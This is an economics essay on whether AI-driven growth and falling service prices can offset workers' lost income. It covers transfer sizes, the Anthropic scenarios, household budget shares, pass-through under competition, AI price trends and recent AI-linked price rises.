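In *AI, Guaranteed Income, and the "Which Way Is Up?" Problem*, Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, says he likes a guaranteed income in the abstract but would first make sure that everyone has access to food, housing, health care and child care. Millions of American parents can't afford child care, and many have inadequate housing or health care. A payment of $1,000 a month would not cover all of these. He thinks a guaranteed income makes more sense in countries that already have a fuller welfare state.

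Baker assumes that AI does not take all the jobs. If it did, people would still need cash for everything the state did not provide. But his priorities have an advantage when nobody knows which prices will fall. Someone who receives $12,000 a year loses out if health care costs rise faster than the payment. If the state guarantees the care itself, taxpayers bear that risk and save money if AI makes treatment cheaper.

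He also objects to the view that markets produce inequality and governments then correct it. He estimates that government-granted patents and copyrights redistribute more than $1 trillion a year to the people who benefit from them. Weakening them would lower prices without a new tax, as Korinek and Stiglitz's shorter patents would.

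## The case that growth makes the needed transfer small

If workers' share of national income falls sharply, the economy has to grow a lot to keep their total pay from falling. The economist Alex Tabarrok argued on the blog Marginal Revolution in September 2026 that AI could bring enough growth to do this, or at least enough that a fairly small transfer could make up the difference.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

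Labour income is GDP multiplied by labour's share of GDP. Tabarrok assumes that without AI, real GDP per person would grow by 2% a year and workers would keep getting 60% of it. After ten years, an economy that started at 100 would have reached 122, and workers would receive 73. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, the kind of figure that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic talk about. GDP then reaches 259, which is 2.13 times the no-AI figure. Workers need 73 of that 259 to be as well off as they would have been without AI, or 28%. Their share can therefore fall by more than half without costing them anything as a group. (These are real quantities, so the 259 already includes the gain from cheaper AI services.)

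For any growth rate g, the labour share at which workers break even after ten years is

60% × (1.02 ÷ (1 + g))^10

If the actual share is lower than this, the difference is the transfer that workers need, as a percentage of GDP. Tabarrok applies the calculation to three views of AI:

| View of AI | Growth per year | GDP, relative to the no-AI path | Break-even labour share | Actual labour share | Transfer needed |
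|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 2.1% | 1.01 | 59.3% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| Optimist | 4.1% | 1.23 | 48.9% | 51.4% | none |
| Techno-optimist | 10% | 2.13 | 28.2% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

The pessimist, who follows the economist Daron Acemoglu, expects AI to replace few workers because it is not productive enough to replace more of them profitably. Workers still need a transfer, because when AI takes over a task, all the pay for that task goes to someone else, even if the switch saves little. For every 100 units of GDP without AI, output grows by only 1, workers lose almost 3, and owners of capital gain almost 4. Compensating workers would take more than 70% of the owners' gain. In the techno-optimist's scenario, workers lose far more, about 19% of their income, but the owners' income roughly quadruples, and compensation would take only about 9% of the owners' gain. Tabarrok accepts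 that redistribution becomes very difficult if labour's share of income falls sharply and growth stays ordinary.

The result also depends on growth compounding for ten years. If labour's share fell to 22.9% after only five years of 10% growth, GDP would be 1.46 times the no-AI figure and the transfer would have to be 18% of GDP.

### The Anthropic scenarios

Tabarrok treats workers as a single group. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) split them into two in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62% of American workers. All other occupations, such as construction, employ the rest. In the paper, AI directly affects only the cognitive group.

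Their model divides the economy into tasks, each performed by either labour or capital. AI can make a worker faster, and the worker keeps the task, or it can do the task outright, and the pay goes to owners of capital. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so if AI makes building plans cheaper, developers spend less on plans overall and need more builders. People who lose cognitive jobs have to look mainly for non-cognitive work, and many stay unemployed for a while because an engineer can't quickly become an electrician.

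The authors ran three scenarios and attached no probabilities to them. In the extreme one, AI does about half of today's cognitive work by 2030, more than doubles productivity on the tasks it touches, does 90% of them without a worker, and creates no new tasks for people. The results for the start of 2030, compared with an economy without AI, are:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
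| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group almost break even, because their 45% share of an economy that is 32% larger equals about 60% of the original one. By Tabarrok's measure, no transfer is needed. But for every $100 of no-AI GDP, cognitive workers' pay falls from about $37 to $26, while other workers' pay rises from about $23 to $34. Giving cognitive workers back the $11 or $12 they lose would take about 9% of the new GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, its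 pension and health programmes for older people. The remaining GDP would still be more than 20% larger than GDP without AI.

The same scenario needs a transfer of nothing or of 9% of GDP, depending on whether electricians' gains can cancel out paralegals' losses. Suppose a paralegal and an electrician would each have earned $60,000 without AI. In the extreme scenario, the electrician earns about $80,000, while the paralegal earns about $53,000, or nothing if laid off. We can't tell from an aggregate break-even which of these households someone lives in, or whether they own shares that have gone up.

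Even the 9% is probably too low, because gains and losses within the cognitive group still cancel out. The model gives everyone in a group the same wage, and anyone who switches groups earns the full wage in their new occupation immediately. Anthropic's companion page, *What will our economic future look like?*, acknowledges that this gives only a coarse picture of what losing a job costs. It also says some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

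How the loss is spread also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. If wages were fully flexible, cognitive workers' pay would fall by 42% in the extreme scenario, but only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If wages were very rigid, 24% would be unemployed, and those who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than they would without AI.

### Why average pay can rise under automation

The average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7% higher than without AI, even though AI has taken over so much work. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) explains how this can happen. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods. Its machines cost 40 to rent, and workers get the other 60. A new technology then lets the same people and machines produce 110. If anyone can build more machines at the old cost, competition keeps the rent at 40, so workers get 70.

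Companies may also add machines, but they won't pay more for a machine than it adds to output, so the extra machines don't reduce workers' pay. If the extra machines add 50 to output and cost 50 to rent, workers get 70 out of 160. Their share drops from 60% to 44%, but they earn a sixth more than before.

In symbols, total pay is output minus the cost of capital:

wL = F(L, K, θ) − (r + δ)K

Here w is the wage, L the number of workers, K the stock of capital, θ the state of technology, r the interest rate and δ the rate at which machines wear out. When technology improves, total pay changes by

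∂F/∂θ − K × dr/dθ

The first term is the extra output from the same people and machines. The second is the increase in what the existing machines cost. If the interest rate stays the same, the second term is zero and workers get the whole gain.

This simple version has one kind of good and one kind of worker. With several kinds, Caselli and Manning show that the average wage still rises as long as machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data suggest that they have been getting cheaper. Some workers, possibly most, can still lose. Everyone gains if people can move freely between occupations, but that is more plausible for someone choosing a career than for a 50-year-old accountant. Caselli and Manning also compare only economies that have finished adjusting, so their results do not cover the adjustment period.

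If capital is scarce, the assumption of a constant interest rate fails. In the example, if the rent on the original machines rises from 40 to 55, workers get only 55 of the 110 units and are worse off than before. If land is scarce, the assumption of constant returns to scale fails, because doubling the workers and machines may not double output without more land. Landowners can then take the gain, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. Workers can also lose if the new technology weakens competition and companies raise their mark-ups.

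Average wages in the Anthropic model depend heavily on the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental cost. In the extreme scenario, average wages would be 9% lower than without AI if the stock grew by only 1%, and 30% higher if investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return. The researchers lean towards a fairly responsive supply because AI mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two with money from all over the world. Shortages of chips or electricity would make that assumption less realistic.

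They also describe a case much like that of Tabarrok's pessimist. AI's abilities, spread and productivity gains are the same as in the substantial scenario, but AI displaces workers as readily as in the extreme one, and capital expands slowly. GDP rises by 7.2%, and restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of that gain.

Caselli and Manning's argument also depends on people being harder to reproduce than machines. In *Transformative AI*, a Bank of England keynote, Korinek (2026) describes a future much like Trammell and Patel's, in which AI and robots make labour itself reproducible. Caselli and Manning accept that wages would eventually fall to zero if robots were identical to people. They expect that competition would also push all prices to zero, creating total abundance, but note that this could not happen overnight and that they have no model of the transition.

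### Retirement, new entrants and lower taxes on work

In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) welcomed the Anthropic paper but thought it made adjustment look too difficult. He ran its model over ten years instead of stopping in 2030 and found that workers as a group needed a transfer only in the modest scenario.

Tabarrok argues that occupations can shrink without anyone retraining. An accountant retires, a young person chooses nursing over accounting, and neither is unemployed. He concedes that this would not help much by 2030. If careers last about 40 years, retirement alone could shrink an occupation by about 9% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, but cognitive employment in the extreme scenario falls by 21.5%. Over ten years, retirement could shrink the occupation by roughly a quarter, so this argument is much stronger if AI spreads slowly.

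Tabarrok also suggests compensating workers by taxing consumption instead of wages. He expects workers' share of consumption to match their share of GDP in the long run. With a labour share of 45%, workers would pay 45 cents of each dollar that the government moved from wage taxes to consumption taxes, and owners of capital would pay the other 55 cents. Moving taxes worth 5% of GDP would therefore leave workers better off by 2.75% of GDP, without raising total tax revenue. Federal payroll taxes, which fall on wages, bring in about 6% of GDP, enough for such a shift.

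That is less than a third of the 9% that cognitive workers would need, and much of it would go to people whose wages had already risen by a third. Someone with no wages would get no tax cut and would pay more in shops. Tabarrok accepts that unemployed people would still need payments.

He doubts that compensation on this scale is as unprecedented as Korinek and colleagues suggest. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5% of GDP when it abolished slavery. These examples show that governments can find large sums quickly. But the American benefits were an emergency measure and the British payment happened once, while cognitive workers would need their 9% every year. The British payment also went to property owners, not to the people they had enslaved.

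### What faster growth does for the federal budget

A richer country can afford larger transfers, but its government does not automatically have the money for them. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how AI would affect the US federal budget if Congress did not change its policies. It starts from official projections in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056.

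If AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector, GDP is 16% higher after thirty years and debt is lower by 39% of GDP. If all the extra income goes to the richest fifth, who pay higher tax rates, debt is lower by 49% of GDP.

Doubling the productivity boost does not improve the budget further if owners of capital receive all the gains. GDP is then 35% higher, but debt is still lower by only 49% of GDP, because the government would collect an estimated 15% of this capital income, compared with an average tax rate of 26% for the richest fifth. If the same people received the gains as a mixture of wages and capital income, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP. Unless tax law changes, the government therefore collects the least from each extra dollar when labour's share of income falls furthest.

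Dynan and colleagues also warn that the improvement may be "partly illusory". Of the 39 points in the mildest scenario, 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP, and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. For example, pensions for people who have already retired rise with prices, so pensioners fall behind workers when wages grow faster than prices. But Congress has tended to keep revenue and much of its spending roughly stable relative to GDP. A government that counts on these savings to fund new transfers is partly relying on existing transfers falling behind other people's incomes.

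The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, is less worried about revenue. It expects most displaced workers to find new occupations, as in earlier waves of technological change, and advises against redesigning the tax system on the assumption that labour income will decline (ITIF 2026). Following this advice would rule out making Tabarrok's tax shift in advance, although the shift would matter most if ITIF turned out to be wrong.

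Growth may not make voters more willing to pay. Dynan and colleagues point out that real median personal income in the United States is more than 50% higher than it was half a century ago, yet the public shows little support for raising taxes or cutting benefits.

Real programmes also cost more than the minimum transfer in Tabarrok's calculation, because governments cannot compensate only the people who lost out, and by exactly the amounts they lost. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying everyone $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is about a sixth of current American GDP, and almost as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest.

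## Which household budgets contain the services AI can cheapen

Price cuts can replace transfers only if they apply to things that poorer people buy. The best American evidence on what households buy is the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which collects income and spending data from a sample of households. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026) reports that the average household spent $81,905 in 2025, including 33.9% on housing, 16.5% on transport, 13.0% on food, 7.9% on health care and 1.9% on education.

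### Budget shares by income

The bureau also ranks households by income before tax and divides them into fifths. In 2025 households in the poorest fifth spent an average of $37,935 and had an average income of $18,125, while those in the richest fifth spent $159,512 and had an income of $286,188. The poorest fifth can spend about twice its income partly because many of its members are retired and live on savings. *2023 Table 1101. Quintiles of income before taxes* shows that this group had only one earner for every two households and that 31% of its households owned a home without a mortgage.

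Because of this gap, food's share of a household budget depends on whether it is measured against income or spending. In 2024, the poorest fifth spent 33.0% of its income on food, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises*, but food made up only 16% of its spending. The National Women's Law Center's *Squeezing the Budget* (2026) uses income, which suits a study of hardship. Spending is the better measure here because a price cut saves people money on what they buy, whether or not they pay for it out of income.

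The table gives each fifth's spending by category in 2024. Most figures are the 2023 amounts plus the changes that Meyers, Paulin and Thiel report for 2024. The totals are from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2025), and the richest fifth's education spending is from *Expenditures* (2025) in FRED, a Federal Reserve database.

| | Poorest fifth | Middle fifth | Richest fifth |
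|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $14,560 (41.6%) | $24,090 (36.0%) | $44,030 (29.3%) |
| Food | $5,500 (15.7%) | $9,100 (13.6%) | $16,990 (11.3%) |
| Transport | $5,110 (14.6%) | $11,660 (17.4%) | $25,380 (16.9%) |
| Health care | $3,450 (9.8%) | $5,680 (8.5%) | $9,770 (6.5%) |
| Education | $830 (2.4%) | $750 (1.1%) | $4,490 (3.0%) |
| Miscellaneous, including legal and financial fees | $620 (1.8%) | $1,180 (1.8%) | $2,090 (1.4%) |
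| All spending | $35,050 | $66,900 | $150,340 |

AI that runs on a computer could soon cheapen work done mostly with words, numbers and images, such as drafting a contract, preparing a tax return, tutoring, reading a scan or processing an insurance claim. In household budgets, this work falls under health care, education and "miscellaneous". Miscellaneous also includes bank charges, funerals and union dues, so lawyers' and accountants' fees must take up less of the budget than the 1.4% to 1.8% shown for that category.

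AI would need robots to make food and transport cheaper. Software can plan a delivery route or a menu, but somebody still has to pick the fruit, cook the meal and repair the car. The same is true of much of health care, because nursing and surgery are physical work.

Land limits how far housing costs can fall. The average household spent $27,790 on housing in 2025, of which $17,626 went to shelter (rent, mortgage interest, property tax and upkeep) and most of the rest to utilities, furniture and household services. Robots could make a house cheaper to build and maintain, but they can't add land within half an hour of central Boston.

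### What a price fall would save

It is hard to say how much of health care or education AI can cheapen without robots, so the calculation below uses a broad estimate and a narrow one. The broad estimate includes all spending on health care, education and miscellaneous items. It is a ceiling, since it assumes that operations, drugs and funerals get cheaper too. The narrow estimate includes a fifth of health care spending, roughly the share that the average household pays directly for medical services, and, as a guess, half of the other two categories.

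Both estimates assume that households keep buying the same things, that their incomes and all other prices stay the same, and that buyers receive the whole price cut, including the part that has to reach them through lower insurance premiums.

| | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad estimate:** share of spending | 14.0% | 10.9% |
| Saving from a 50% price fall | $2,450 (7.0%) | $8,180 (5.4%) |
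| Saving from a 90% price fall | $4,400 (12.6%) | $14,720 (9.8%) |
| **Narrow estimate:** share of spending | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Saving from a 50% price fall | $710 (2.0%) | $2,620 (1.7%) |
| Saving from a 90% price fall | $1,270 (3.6%) | $4,720 (3.1%) |

The richest fifth saves more than three times as many dollars, but the poorest fifth saves a slightly larger percentage of its spending. Much of that percentage difference arises because the survey counts Social Security deductions and retirement saving as spending, and these make up about 18% of the richest fifth's total but about 2% of the poorest fifth's. Without them, the broad estimate covers 14% of the poorest fifth's budget and 13% of the richest fifth's. Cheaper professional services would therefore do little to change the gap between rich and poor.

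If we assume the elasticity of 0.6 used earlier instead of a fixed basket, a 90% price fall raises the poorest fifth's real income by 25% on the broad estimate and 6% on the narrow one. The richest fifth's real income rises by 18% and 5%, respectively.

None of this comes close to replacing a lost wage. To break even, the bookkeeper whose pay halved needed prices to fall 90% across at least 40% of the household's budget, even after allowing for substitution. The broad estimate covers 11% of the middle fifth's budget. Adding all of its food and transport brings the total to 42%, so the bookkeeper would break even only if robots also cut the price of groceries, petrol and cars by 90%.

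These are averages, and spending on tuition and legal fees varies widely between households. A family with a child at college could save thousands of dollars, while a retired couple might save nothing.

### Where the savings go when somebody else pays

Insurers, employers and governments pay directly for most of the health care and schooling that households use. US health spending was about $4.9 trillion in 2023, or roughly $36,000 per household, according to the federal government's health accounts. Meyers and colleagues found that households reported spending an average of $6,159 on health care that year, about two-thirds of it on insurance premiums. American public schools spend around $16,000 a year per pupil, and hardly any of this appears in family budgets.

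If AI makes a scan cheaper to read and the hospital lowers its charge, an insurer or a government usually saves first. Those savings can reach households in several ways.

The most direct way for these savings to reach households is through lower premiums. Competition pushes insurers to lower them, and so does federal law, which requires most health insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and quality improvement or refund the difference. But employers pay most of the premium for the typical worker with family cover. The health research organisation KFF put the average cost of a family plan at just under $27,000 in 2025, of which the worker paid about $6,850. If AI cut that cost by 10% and the split stayed the same, the worker would save about $685 and the employer about $2,000.

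Employers might pass on their share of any savings on premiums as higher wages. *The Labor Market Effects of Rising Health Insurance Premiums* (Baicker and Chandra, 2006) found that a 10% rise in premiums lowered the wages of workers with employer insurance by about 2.3%. Lower premiums would probably raise wages somewhat, although employers may be slower to raise pay than they were to hold it down. People without a job that provides insurance would gain nothing this way.

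Governments could use their savings to cut taxes, borrow less or pay for something else. A cut in income tax would give little to the poorest fifth of households. In 2023 their average income was $15,596 before tax and $16,171 after tax, because their refunds and credits were larger than the tax they paid. The richest fifth paid more than $53,000 per household in tax.

Patients may also get more care for the same money. Someone with good insurance might already pay nothing for a consultation, so they wouldn't save money if it cost the insurer less, but they could get a shorter wait or a longer appointment. That would benefit them without leaving them more money for rent. Doctors and hospitals could also bill for more services in response, which would use up the savings without necessarily making patients healthier.

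Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and state schools are already forms of redistribution. Making their services cheaper lowers the cost of that redistribution but does not replace it.

If AI cut the cost of a school place from $16,000 to $12,000, taxpayers would save $4,000 and the child's parents would still pay nothing. If the government then closed the school and parents had to pay for teaching themselves, a family with the average income of the poorest fifth would have to spend two-thirds of its income on each child's schooling. Even if the cost fell by 90%, to $1,600, the family would spend about 9% of its income per child. But at that cost, the government could provide the same schooling and have $14,400 left over per child, enough to pay for a large cash benefit without raising taxes.

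### How landowners can capture the gains

People who save money on lawyers and tutors may spend some of it on housing. If everyone in a city does this and the number of homes stays the same, they bid up rents and end up living in the same flats as before.

The British economist David Ricardo gave the classic explanation of rent in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Suppose three farms of equal size yield 100, 80 and 60 sacks of grain a year for the same work. While there is more than enough of the best land, nobody pays for it. Once the population needs the second farm too, a farmer there would pay up to 20 sacks to move to the first, so the first landlord can charge 20. When the third farm comes into use, the rents rise to 40 and 20. The landlords have done nothing to earn these rents, and the farmers are left with 60 sacks wherever they work. In a modern city,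 a short commute to well-paid jobs raises the rent of land as fertile soil does on farms.

Ricardo thought better farming could lower rents at first, because people could grow the same food on less land. The American writer Henry George was gloomier in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), his attempt to explain why poverty persisted in rich cities. He argued that people's wants have no limit, so labour-saving inventions lead them to produce more, which takes more land and raises rents even if the population does not grow. If machines did all the work, he concluded, wages would fall to nothing and landowners would receive everything. His remedy was a tax on the value of land.

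Modern evidence supports a milder version of this claim. In *No Price Like Home* (2017), Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger found that rising land prices explained about 80% of the increase in house prices across 14 rich countries since the Second World War. But people do not put all their extra income into housing. In *Housing Demand, Cost-of-Living Inequality, and the Affordability Crisis* (2016), David Albouy, Gabriel Ehrlich and Yingyi Liu estimated that a 1% rise in income raises the amount of housing people want by about two-thirds of 1%, and that a 1% rise in rents lowers it by about the same amount.

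These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much rents would rise if cheaper services made everyone in a city richer:

rent rise ≈ (income elasticity × income gain) ÷ (price elasticity + supply elasticity)

The supply elasticity is the percentage by which the housing stock grows when prices rise by 1%. In *The Geographic Determinants of Housing Supply* (2010), Albert Saiz put it at about 0.6 in Los Angeles and Miami, where water, steep slopes and planning rules limit building, and at about 1.75 for American cities on average. For a 10% gain in real income, the results are:

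| Supply of homes | Rise in rents | Loss to a household that spends 30% of its budget on rent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10% | 3.0% of its budget |
| Like Los Angeles (0.6) | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| American average (1.75) | 2.8% | 0.8% |

Even with a fixed supply, landlords would take about three-tenths of this household's gain, which is a serious loss but much less than George predicted. The first row is probably the best guide to the first few years, because cities build slowly.

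Rising rents would mainly hurt poorer people. In 2023, 56% of the poorest fifth rented their homes, compared with 13% of the richest fifth. Homeowners are largely protected from higher rents, and landlords profit from them. A renter's gain may also be much smaller than the city's average. Someone in Los Angeles who has lost their job to AI and never paid for a lawyer would face the same 5.3% rent increase as their neighbours but not get the 10% gain.

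Recent spending figures fit this pattern only loosely. The middle fifth spent $1,512 more in 2024 than in 2023, and $1,419 of that went on housing. Housing accounted for $620 of the poorest fifth's $1,282 increase and $136 of the richest fifth's $661 increase. One year of survey data is noisy, and Meyers and colleagues attribute part of the increase to high mortgage rates.

### Building more, or moving away

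Landlords can capture much less if cities allow more building. Brian Asquith, Evan Mast and Davin Reed, in *Local Effects of Large New Apartment Buildings in Low-Income Areas* (2023), found that a new apartment building lowered rents in nearby buildings by about 6% compared with buildings slightly further away. Robots that made construction cheaper would also help, at least where planning rules allow building. But in the most expensive cities, most of the price of a home is for the land and permission to build on it.

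People can also move. In *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?* (2017), Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag compared lawyers and janitors in the New York area with those in the Deep South. In 1960, both earned more in New York after paying for housing. By 2010, the lawyers still did, but the janitors' extra housing costs exceeded their extra pay. Low-paid workers therefore have good reason to leave expensive cities, and many have.

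Moving might be easier in a world with less work, because people without jobs do not need to live near employers. A pensioner can already live cheaply in a small town in Ohio. But a person who moves there leaves family behind and loses the chance of finding work in the city.

### A price collapse and a payment of the same value

On the broad estimate, a 50% price fall saves American households about $610 billion a year, or an average of $4,490 each. Suppose a government instead paid every household $4,490 and raised the money with a flat tax on spending, which would have to be about 5.7%. The annual results, leaving out any change in rents, would be:

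| | Saving from the price fall | Payment | Payment after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $2,450 | $4,490 | +$2,480 |
| Second fifth | $3,000 | $4,490 | +$1,630 |
| Middle fifth | $3,800 | $4,490 | +$660 |
| Fourth fifth | $5,030 | $4,490 | −$660 |
| Richest fifth | $8,180 | $4,490 | −$4,110 |

The poorest fifth gains about as much from the price fall as from the payment. It receives only 11% of the total saving from the price fall, but its gain from the payment is reduced because it pays 9% of the tax that funds it. Every other group gains more from the price fall, at least as buyers.

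The poorest households would gain less if the government paid each person instead of each household. Each person would get about $1,825, but households in the richest fifth have twice as many people as those in the poorest fifth, 3.2 against 1.6, so they would receive twice as much. After tax, the poorest fifth would gain only about $900, far less than from the price fall.

A government could also give the whole $610 billion to the poorest fifth of households. Each would get about $22,450, which is more than the group's average income before tax. Savings from a $610 billion fall in service prices can't be targeted this way. A laid-off warehouse worker on Medicaid, with no tuition or legal bills, could save almost nothing.

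## Whether lower costs reach the buyer

The estimates of what households would save assumed that buyers receive all of any cost reduction. Pass-through is the share of a cost reduction that buyers receive as a lower price, and it depends mostly on how much competition the seller faces.

### How much of a cost cut a seller passes on

Suppose a will costs a law firm $100 to draft. Nobody would pay $200 for one, and every dollar off that price brings in one more client. If many firms offer identical wills, competition holds the price at $100, because a firm that charged more would lose its clients to a rival. When AI cuts the cost to $20, the price also drops to $20.

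A firm with no rivals charges whatever earns it the most. Its profit is the margin on each will times the number of clients:

profit = (price − cost) × (200 − price)

The firm's profit is highest when its price is halfway between its cost and $200, so when its cost falls from $100 to $20, it cuts its price from $150 to $110. The price falls by half as much as the cost, as it would for any monopolist with straight-line demand and a constant cost per unit. Clients are better off, but the firm's profit rises from $2,500 to $8,100, an increase twice as large as the clients' gain.

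With a few rivals, the result lies in between. In the standard model, where n equal firms each decide how much to sell, pass-through is n ÷ (n + 1):

| Number of firms | Price when a will costs $100 | Price when a will costs $20 | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | $110 | 50% |
| 2 | $133 | $80 | 67% |
| 4 | $120 | $56 | 80% |
| Many | $100 | $20 | 100% |

If everything in the broad estimate of AI-exposed spending followed this pattern, cutting costs by 80% would save the poorest fifth of American households 11% of their spending under competition, but less than 4% under monopoly.

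The result that a monopolist passes on half of a cost cut assumes straight-line demand. If every 1% rise in price instead drives away about 2% of clients, a monopolist always charges twice its cost. When the cost of a will falls by 80%, from $100 to $20, the price also falls by 80%, from $200 to $40. Prices can therefore fall sharply even under a monopoly.

Several sellers may also each keep part of the saving. If a software company with no rivals sells its drafting tool to a law firm with no rivals, each passes on half of any fall in its own costs, so only a quarter of a fall in the software company's costs reaches the client.

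Regulation and insurance can prevent any of the savings from reaching the buyer. If a public insurer pays a fixed fee of $60 for reading a scan, a clinic that cuts its cost from $50 to $5 still collects $60 until officials revise the fee.

### How little innovators used to keep

In the past, buyers have received nearly all of the gains from new technology. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations in American non-farm business between 1948 and 2001. He based this on a model fitted to data on productivity and profits. In the model, innovators at first keep part of the cost saving as extra profit, then lose it as others copy them. Innovators seemed to keep about 7% at first, and he judged that this share fell by around a fifth each year.

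This is an average over half a century of inventions, many of them easy to copy, so a few companies may have kept far more. AI may be harder to copy, since few companies can afford to train a leading model. Those companies have to charge more than the model costs to run in order to recover the cost of training it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put pressure on companies to lower prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, and that the leading models changed frequently. But most firms relied mainly on a single model. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites March 2026 polling in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used open models. Most customers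 don't use the alternative even at a tenth of the price, so the leading companies have some power over what they charge.

Companies that sell AI services have not necessarily made money at today's low prices. Investors may be subsidizing some of those prices, which could rise once the investors want a return.

### What AI itself costs

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 7% a year to more than 90%, mainly because they measure different things. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 list prices for AI models that work with text and code. Developers pay for these models by the token, a fragment of a word. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of an identical model fell by about 7% a year. After adjusting for quality, Zhu put the fall at about 40% a year. (The first version of the paper gave 52%, but that included a month in which the source of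 the prices had changed.)

The gap arises because AI companies mostly release better models instead of cutting the prices of old ones. Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens for a model, then releases a much better one at the same price. An index that follows identical products shows no fall, yet customers now get more for their money. To capture this, Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on standard tests, then estimated how the price of a given capability changed from month to month. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from better models.

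The 40% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. Some models may have been trained on the test questions, which would exaggerate their progress. Leaving out six suspect tests lowers the estimate to around 30%. Half of the fall came in just two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

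Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, track only the cheapest way to reach a given test score and find that the price falls much faster, 13-fold a year. That is slightly faster than Altman's estimate. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Zhu averages over everything on sale, including expensive models, so both findings can be right. A customer has to keep switching to the cheapest adequate model to get the 13-fold fall.

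Many customers spend the savings from cheaper AI on better AI. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that a given level of performance gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while running the most advanced models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive. Newer models often reason at length before answering, which uses more tokens. If the price of a token falls by 90% but a task uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs the same. Zhu could not determine whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen or risen, partly because nobody had measured token use month by month.

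Demirer and colleagues tentatively estimate that a 10% price cut leads customers to buy just over 10% more AI, at least in the short run. Total spending therefore hardly changes, as in the Cobb-Douglas case.

Cheaper AI also does little to lower the price of a service that still needs a lot of human work. If an accountant charges $200 for a tax return and spends $2 of that on AI, another 90% fall in the price of AI saves $1.80. The other $198 pays for checking the return, talking to the client, insurance against mistakes and the accountant's own income. The return will become much cheaper only if AI replaces most of the human work and competition forces the accountant to lower the fee.

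### The prices that have risen

So far, AI's clearest effect on other prices has been to raise them. Companies are building data centres faster than suppliers can expand. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, six major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion in 2025 to chips, power and specialised labour. O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, lists some of the results, and the Chinese commentators Yang Yanqing and An Xu (2026), in *The AI Dividend Has Not Arrived, but the Inflation Shock Has*, compare electricity with consumer prices as a whole:

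| United States, 2026 | Rise over a year | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and electronic components, producer prices | 26.0% | April |
| Computers and related equipment, producer prices | 7.8% | February |
| Application software, producer prices | 8.5% | May |
| Engineering for power and utility projects, producer prices | 7.3% | May |
| Software and accessories, consumer prices | 14.5% | May |
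| Electricity, consumer prices | 5.9% | May |
| All consumer prices | 4.2% | May |

Each of the first five was the largest rise on record. Apple raised the prices of its MacBooks and iPads by 17% to 25% in June because data centres were buying so much memory, according to Charles Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns*. Madison365's *AI is making your life more expensive* reports that Microsoft raised Xbox prices by about 25% for similar reasons.

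Carollo and colleagues conclude that these increases have been large enough to push up overall inflation, while AI's effect on national productivity still appears small. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but most of that improvement began before generative AI spread. Buyers have therefore started paying for the building of AI before receiving most of the savings from its use. This could reverse once the data centres are running and companies have learned to use AI.

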